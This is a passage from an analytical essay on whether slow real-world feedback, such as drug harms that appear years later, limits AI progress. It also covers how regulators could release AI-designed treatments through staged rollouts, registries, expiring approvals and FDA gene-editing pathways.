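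So the delay limits how soon safety can be verified but, with some exceptions, has little effect on capability or deployment. Regulators make companies wait for trial results before selling a drug, though rarely for ten-year results. A public scandal can make people avoid later products that are safe. In some fields, as with the early CAR-T cancer therapies, designers can't make the next version until they see how patients respond to the current one.

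People who intend harm don't wait for safety data. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, an attacker with a powerful AI could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

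AI systems can also cause harms that take time to appear. Ord warns that larger jumps in ability from one model to the next would leave society no opportunity to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. If a harmful effect takes a year to become obvious and a company releases a new model every three months, it will have released four more models by the time anyone notices.

Governments could make such delays slow a takeoff by requiring companies to wait. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. The rule, rather than the delay alone, would then slow the takeoff.

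### Can AI learn from outcomes that arrive late?

Slow feedback could still hold back AI abilities by limiting how much AI can practice. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. A model can go through more than 500,000 rounds of attempt and correction in a year if checking a piece of code takes a minute, but only two rounds in a decade if the outcome is a patient's health after five years.

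Practicing on many problems in parallel only partly makes up for slow feedback. A developer can give a model thousands of coding problems at once, but there are few drug histories to learn from. Doernberg's cohort covers 19 years of FDA approvals and includes 560 new drugs, of which 130 drew a safety action. That is a very small training set for something as varied as drug harm, and many of those actions reflect regulators' decisions as much as biology.

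Chan and colleagues therefore expect that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback than AI research does. Teslo makes a similar argument about drug design. Ord goes further and suggests that performance may level off wherever answers can't be checked automatically, even with unlimited computing power.

Whether real-world delays slow an AI takeoff depends on how well AI skills carry over from tasks that can be checked quickly to tasks that can't. Amodei told Patel that they already carry over to a substantial degree, and he expects training on many kinds of checkable tasks to work as training on broad text did. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text were poor at anything else, but models trained on a broad sample of the internet could do tasks they had never seen. He is 90% confident that AI will match "a country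 of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt about its abilities concerns tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR.

Amodei has seen more of these models than most people, but he also sells them, and he gave no measurements in the interview. The published evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. These predictions require judgement, so the results support Amodei, but the studies come from AI research, where experiments usually settle such questions within days. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found that many AI-written code changes that pass automatic tests aren't good enough for a project to accept. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between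 AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Tasks with late outcomes also differ from tasks that are hard to judge. Readers may never agree whether a novel is good, but after ten years it is often fairly clear whether a drug caused cancer. Developers can therefore train a model on old cases by giving it only what people knew in 2005 and asking it to predict what happened by 2015. This should help most with drugs that resemble earlier ones. For a new kind of treatment, the model would have to reason from biology it learned elsewhere, and it might do that very well.

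It is difficult to measure how well AI models can predict the effects of new treatments. Their training data includes reports that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, so a correct "prediction" about that drug doesn't show that a model could have predicted the harm in advance. Developers could train a model only on documents written before a certain date, but it would have much less training data and would probably be weaker than the models people use. The cleanest test is to record today's predictions about new treatments and compare them with what happens to patients. For ten-year outcomes, that means waiting until 2036.

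## How should AI-designed treatments be released when some harms appear years later?

The best way to release a treatment depends mainly on how ill the patients are and whether doctors can undo its effects, and much less on whether AI designed it. But AI could greatly increase the number of new treatments, and therefore the number with late harms that nobody has discovered yet.

### How many drugs have a harm nobody has found?

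If approvals run at a steady rate, a rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives the number of drugs on sale that have an undiscovered harm:

*drugs with an undiscovered harm = approvals per year × share later affected × average delay*

In the cohort of 222 drugs described earlier, 32% had at least one safety action, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. If we assume 50 approvals a year and use the median in place of the average, the formula gives about 67 drugs. If AI raised approvals to 500 a year and nothing else changed, the result would be about 670. To keep it at 67, regulators would have to find each harm within about five months, or the share of affected drugs would have to fall to 3.2%.

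These figures are rough and may be too low, because a few very long delays probably make the average delay longer than the median, and no cohort includes harms that are still unknown. On the other hand, Doernberg and colleagues found safety actions for only 23.2% of drugs in their larger cohort, which would lower the estimate from 670 to about 490 if the delay were the same. Most of these harms lead to a warning, not a withdrawal. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market, so perhaps 28 of the 670 would be dangerous enough to withdraw.

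The increase would be hard to notice at first. Suppose every harm takes exactly 4.2 years to find. At 50 approvals a year, regulators find 16 affected drugs a year. If approvals jump to 500, companies release 160 affected drugs a year, but regulators still find only 16 a year for the first 4.2 years. Anyone comparing safety actions with approvals during that time would count about three actions per hundred approvals instead of 32, and might conclude that AI had made drugs ten times safer.

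The good phase 1 results of AI-enabled programmes suggest that AI might make drugs safer, though phase 1 trials are too short to show late harms. But AI could also spread one flaw across many drugs. Suppose 100 drugs each have a 5% chance of a late harm. If the risks are independent, about five drugs will have it, and more than 12 almost never will. If one model designed all 100 and the risk comes from a single flaw in that model, there is a 95% chance that none has the harm and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average is five in both cases, but the worst case is far worse when the drugs share a flaw. Once one drug caused harm, doctors would at least know to suspect the other 99, provided the companies had recorded which model designed each drug.

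The delay could also grow, because AI could add new drugs without adding patients. If ten drugs share the patients who would have taken one, each has a tenth as many users. In the earlier heart attack example, it took two years to detect a 50% increase in risk among 10,000 people. With 1,000 people, it would take about 20 years.

### How many people take a treatment before a late harm appears?

Suppose a treatment harms 1% of users after exactly five years, and regulators stop its use as soon as the first cases appear. The table compares three speeds of uptake, with each year's new users starting on 1 January.

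| Uptake | New users each year | People exposed after five years | Harmed, if stopping prevents the harm | Harmed, if nobody can undo the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 5,000 | 25,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Gradual | 20,000, rising to 100,000 | 300,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Immediate | 1 million | 5 million | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The first cases appear at the end of year five in every row, so faster uptake exposes more people without revealing the harm any sooner. By then, only the people who started in the first year have used the treatment long enough for the harm to appear. People who start in years two to five take the same risk, but their cases come too late to help doctors discover it by the end of year five.

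Uptake can be very fast, as it was with semaglutide and the COVID-19 vaccines.

Restricting uptake works best when the harm is an illness that is otherwise rare, because 50 cases among 5,000 people would be easy to spot. If the treatment slightly raised the risk of heart attacks instead, 5,000 first-year users would be too few to detect the increase, and it would be worth exposing more people in the first year.

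### What does waiting cost?

Every year of restriction also keeps a useful treatment from people who need it. Suppose two new treatments have already proved effective in trials, but each has a 10% chance of a late harm that would kill 5% of the people who take the treatment. One is for a disease that kills 80% of patients within five years, and the treatment cuts that to 40%. The other is for healthy people, 0.5% of whom would die of heart disease in the same period, and it prevents a fifth of those deaths.

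| Effect of releasing it five years sooner | Fatal disease | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Deaths prevented | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths from a late harm | 50 | 50,000 |
| Deaths if the late harm turns out to be real | 500 | 500,000 |

Patients with the fatal disease should get the treatment at once, because it would save eight times as many lives as it took even if the late harm were certain. For healthy people, early release does more harm than good on average unless the chance of the late harm is below 2%. Under the earlier formula, a clean record lowers that chance from 10% to 2% only once about 82% of such harms would have appeared.

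The comparison assumes that the treatment works. If the treatment for the fatal disease had only a one in ten chance of working, early release would prevent 400 deaths on average instead of 4,000. That is still more than the expected number of late deaths, but patients might also suffer immediate side effects or miss a better treatment.

People also learn nothing from waiting unless someone takes the treatment in the meantime. One example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Starting in September 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed its American approval by asking for better safety evidence. By the time the German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, it had injured thousands of babies in other countries but very few in the United States. The delay protected Americans because women abroad were taking the drug and because the harm was visible at birth. If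 the harm had taken 20 years to appear, as with DES, waiting 14 months would not have revealed it.

### Faster approval or stronger proof?

Amodei gives more weight to the harm done by delay. He told Patel that he would "deregulate a lot of the stuff around the health benefits of AI" and that he worries more about the drug approval process than about laws on chatbots. He also called for much stronger AI safety legislation, beginning with transparency. He is only a little worried that rich countries will get new treatments too slowly, because regulators find it hard to hold back a product that is clearly the best and makes a lot of money. He worries more about poor countries and about people in places like rural Mississippi.

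The mixed record of early access to cancer drugs partly supports him, because patients gained many years of life overall.

Teslo also wants faster trials, but more by changing the rules than by improving drug design. She distinguishes early trials, which mainly help researchers learn, from large late ones, which mainly confirm that a drug works and is safe. For most first trials of conventional drugs, she would let companies notify the FDA rather than ask its permission. The FDA could still inspect or halt any trial, and would step in where the risk is high, as with new kinds of gene therapy. This division seems sensible because a small trial exposes few people and doctors can usually stop giving a conventional drug.

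People who want stronger proof before approval point out that a drug is difficult to evaluate afterwards. Patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and companies have less reason to pay for one. The FDA has sometimes insisted on stronger proof too. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), an American law firm, it recently refused several rare-disease treatments whose developers had compared patients with past or untreated cases, and it asked for randomised trials instead.

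The two sides often have different drugs in mind. Amodei's argument is strongest for a treatment that visibly saves dying patients, while the case for requiring more proof is strongest for a drug that millions of healthy people would take for decades. Neither argument justifies using the same release rule for both kinds of treatment.

### Releasing a treatment to growing groups

The simplest way to limit exposure is to start with a few people and expand only if they stay well. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms began within about 90 minutes, after all six had received the drug. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Waiting a day after the first dose would have spared the other five. Regulators now expect researchers to leave a gap between doses for the first people who receive a new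 drug.

The same method can work for slower harms, but the wait between groups has to be as long as the harm takes to appear. If a treatment might cause cancer after five years, doubling the number of users every six months would expose about a thousand times as many people by the time the first group reached year five. Pausing after the first group would avoid this, but everyone else would go five years without the treatment. That is usually too long for patients with a fatal disease. It may be reasonable for a drug meant to keep healthy people healthy, and the first group could be the people at highest risk of the disease, who have the most to gain.

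### Randomising who gets it first

When a treatment can't reach everyone at once, a government can choose by lottery which areas get it first. People in the other areas are then a fair comparison group, which removes the confounding that made the semaglutide studies hard to interpret.

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, was released in stages. A large trial had found more meningitis among vaccinated children than among others, and more deaths among vaccinated girls. Either finding could have been due to chance. In 2019 Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began using the vaccine in some areas, chosen at random, and held it back in others. Two years of data from hundreds of thousands of children showed neither problem, and the World Health Organization recommended the vaccine for wider use in October 2021.

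The answer was reassuring but took years to arrive. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and malaria killed several hundred thousand African children in each of the next six years. The vaccine gives only partial protection, so it could not have saved most of them, but starting the randomised rollout earlier would have saved some. Planning and funding the programme took up most of the delay before 2019.

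A randomised rollout can also help with late harms. If half the areas, chosen at random, start in 2026 and the rest in 2028, a harm that takes five years to appear will show up from 2031 in the first group and from 2033 in the second. Analysts can use those two years to compare the groups and identify the treatment as the cause, although people in both groups will already have been exposed.

In 1986, researchers in The Gambia began introducing hepatitis B vaccine for infants area by area, in random order, over four years. They wanted to know whether it would prevent liver cancer, and expected to wait about 30 years to find out. The vaccine was at first too scarce and expensive to give to every baby, so randomizing the order did not withhold any available doses. AI-designed treatments may often be scarce in their first years too, especially those that are hard to manufacture, and governments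 could likewise introduce them in random order to study their long-term effects.

### Do registries and required studies work?

A registry records everyone who receives a treatment and what happens to them. It can work very well when doctors must use it and someone acts on the results. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. From 1990, American pharmacists could supply it only to registered patients with recent blood tests. Among 99,502 patients in the first five years, 382 developed this condition and 12 died of it. At earlier rates, there would have been about 1,000 cases and up to 149 deaths. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but the difference is large. The rule also made the drug harder to get, and the FDA ended it in 2025 after concluding it was no longer necessary.

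Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a quick response. In 2007, Australia's national joint replacement registry showed that surgeons had to replace one type of metal hip, the ASR, unusually often. The manufacturer, DePuy, didn't recall it worldwide until August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

Regulators can also require companies to run studies after approval, but companies often finish them late or never start them. In 2017 Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported that, of 614 such studies FDA had requested in 2009 and 2010, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20% after five to six years. If AI multiplies approvals by ten, FDA will have ten times as many studies to monitor. Requiring companies to enrol the first patients before approval would help, because a study already running is harder to abandon. In 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to require this for confirmatory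 trials of drugs with accelerated approval.

A small company may not last long enough to follow patients for decades. A national health system that already links prescriptions, cancer diagnoses and deaths can keep tracking them after the company closes, at little extra cost. AI could search these records for signs of delayed harm from every treatment at once.

### Approvals that expire

A regulator can also approve a product for a limited time, so that it leaves the market unless new evidence supports it. Japan has allowed this since 2014 for regenerative products, including cell and gene therapies. Once a company shows that its product is safe and likely to work, it can sell the product for up to seven years while it collects more evidence, and regulators can extend that period.

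Two early products were conditionally approved but later left the market. HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, was approved in 2015 after a study of seven patients. Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, was approved in 2019. In the summer of 2024, a government panel decided that the evidence for HeartSheet did not justify full approval, and Collategene's developer withdrew its application after later data failed to confirm the early results.

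The expiry date worked in that neither product stayed on sale by default. But removal took nearly nine years for HeartSheet and five for Collategene, while patients and Japan's health insurance paid for treatments that nobody had shown to work. Both products failed for lack of benefit, so they provide little evidence about whether expiry dates help detect harms that appear late. A seven-year limit would miss many of the cancers described earlier.

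The European Union's conditional approvals last one year, and the company has to apply to renew them. In the United States, the FDA has to act to remove a drug with accelerated approval, which puts more of the burden on the regulator. An expiry date is better suited to a large number of new drugs, because if an overstretched regulator does nothing, the drug is withdrawn instead of staying on sale. Expiry dates could also remove good drugs by accident, so regulators would need a way to extend an approval when a study is simply late.

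### Treatments that nobody can take back

Early detection helps much more when patients can stop the treatment. In the uptake table above, finding the harm after five years saved most users of a drug they could stop taking, but it came too late for everyone who had received a permanent treatment. Doctors can watch those patients more closely and treat the harm early, as they do after Skysona, but they can't remove the cause.

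Some treatments are easier to reverse than others. The risk of unusual fractures from bisphosphonates falls quickly after patients stop taking them, but stopping DES did nothing for daughters already exposed in the womb. The effects of RNA-based drugs generally wear off within weeks or months, while gene edits are permanent.

Designers can sometimes build in a way to stop a treatment after it has been given. In a study published in 2011, doctors gave patients donor immune cells with a "safety switch" gene that kills the cell when the patient takes a certain drug. Four patients developed a dangerous reaction, and one dose of the drug destroyed more than 90% of the engineered cells within 30 minutes. A safety switch wouldn't help a patient who depends on the altered cells, such as a child whose edited liver keeps him alive.

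Organisms that spread are even harder to recall, and they can reach people who never agreed to the risk. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. In places where few people are immune, the virus can pass from child to child and occasionally regain its ability to paralyse. In 2000, on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, scientists for the first time recognised such an outbreak while it was under way, almost 40 years after the vaccine came into use. In 2016 countries stopped routinely using the part of the vaccine that caused most of the outbreaks, but strains already circulating kept causing them. The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused.

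Some engineered organisms are designed to die out. The company Oxitec has released mosquitoes in Florida with a gene that kills their female offspring, so the modified insects should disappear some time after the releases stop. A gene drive is meant to spread a gene through a wild population, so releasing one in a single valley would not be a small first stage if the insects could fly to the next valley. A gene drive therefore needs much more proof of safety before release than a pill does, and the same is true to a lesser degree of gene editing.

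### What do the rules say about AI?

The FDA and EMA apply the same approval standards to a treatment whether or not AI designed it. Their guidance on AI covers how companies use AI to produce evidence about a drug.

The FDA's main document, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a draft with seven steps. A company defines the question and the AI model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The amount of testing depends on the risk. If a company used a model to decide which trial participants could safely go home after a dose, a wrong answer could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. The draft covers AI that replaces some animal tests or sorts reports of side effects,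 but it explicitly excludes drug discovery. In 2026, Drug Discovery News listed the draft as not yet final.

In January 2026 the EMA and FDA issued ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life, which the FDA hopes will reduce the time to market and improve safety monitoring (FDA, 2026). The principles include matching precautions to the risk (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

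In a 2024 paper, EMA considered AI in drug discovery generally low-risk from a regulator's point of view, because the company usually bears the cost when a model performs badly. Stricter standards apply if the company later submits the model's results as evidence. This reasoning is sound for failures that trials detect, since a useless molecule costs the company money and never reaches patients. It is weaker for a late harm that many AI-designed drugs share, because trials would miss it and patients would be harmed.

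Treating AI-designed drugs as a separate class would still be a mistake. Almost every new drug will soon involve AI at some stage, and a familiar kind of molecule is no more dangerous because a model proposed it. A narrower rule could require companies to record which model and version designed each product. This would take little effort and would let regulators trace a flaw shared by products from the same model.

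The rules may change, as FDA (2026) lists a regulatory framework for "super intelligence" among its priorities. American federal agencies now use that term for AI under an executive order. FDA also uses AI itself, which could help if applications multiply. According to Bilodeau, its staff have a language model called Elsa that can write and summarise reports, and in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents to support reviews before approval. FDA's chief AI officer has since left.

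### The plausible-mechanism route

FDA's most important recent change for AI-designed treatments is the "plausible mechanism" route it proposed in February 2026, which doesn't depend on the use of AI. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) describes this route for individualised therapies that correct a known biological cause of disease, such as a single faulty gene. FDA proposed it because no company can run an ordinary trial of a treatment made for one patient. In 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that a team had made in about six months for his particular mutation, which prevented his liver from clearing ammonia.

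A company must still meet the legal standard of substantial evidence that the treatment works, normally from at least one well-controlled study with supporting evidence. But Ropes & Gray explain that the first study in humans can serve as the main evidence, without the usual series of trials. Researchers may compare patients with their own condition before treatment if they know enough about how the disease develops without treatment. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the route could apply to "any diseases, even common" if they meet the criteria, and expected applications to overwhelm the agency.

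Commenters disagree about the draft. According to Friends of Cancer Research, patient groups think that requiring a well-understood natural history could exclude many rare diseases, and they want treatments that only slow a disease to qualify too. ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study drug effects in large populations, wants FDA to specify that treated patients should be compared with untreated patients from the same period. Ordinary care improves over time, so a treatment can look effective only because the comparison patients fell ill 20 years earlier.

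The route is easy to defend for a child with a fatal disease. The main danger is extending it to common diseases with milder symptoms. If none of ten treated patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk of that harm could still be as high as 26%. A convincing mechanism is good evidence that a treatment will correct its target, but it can't show what else the treatment does, as doctors learned from the SCID-X1 leukaemias.

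In October 2026, FDA went further with a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), which was open for comments until 27 November. It would let one approval cover many versions of a gene-editing treatment. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains that a developer would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide RNA that directs the editor to a patient's mutation. FDA would then treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change, which existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests could support without a new trial. Developers would still have to check each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits.

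AI could fit this system very well, since a model might design a new guide in minutes and predict where it could cut by mistake. Laboratory tests could check those predictions within days or weeks. In April 2026, the FDA issued draft advice on finding unintended edits by sequencing DNA, which it announced in *Guidance supports framework for accelerating development of individualized therapies*. In June, it proposed letting developers reuse existing safety and manufacturing data. Neither change shortens the wait to learn whether an edit eventually causes cancer.

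Versions that share an editor and a delivery method probably share some late harms as well, so pooling their patients makes those harms easier to detect. Suppose the shared parts cause cancer in one patient in 100, and 40 versions have five patients each. Doctors following any one version have a 5% chance of seeing a case. If they pool all 200 patients, the chance is 87%. They would need to follow every patient long enough for the cancer to appear. FDA already advises up to 15 years of follow-up for gene editing, and its draft on monitoring approved cell and gene therapies allows for lifelong follow-up, according to Mondaq. Pooling also requires every hospital to report to the same registry, which regulators could make a condition of approval before the number of versions grows.
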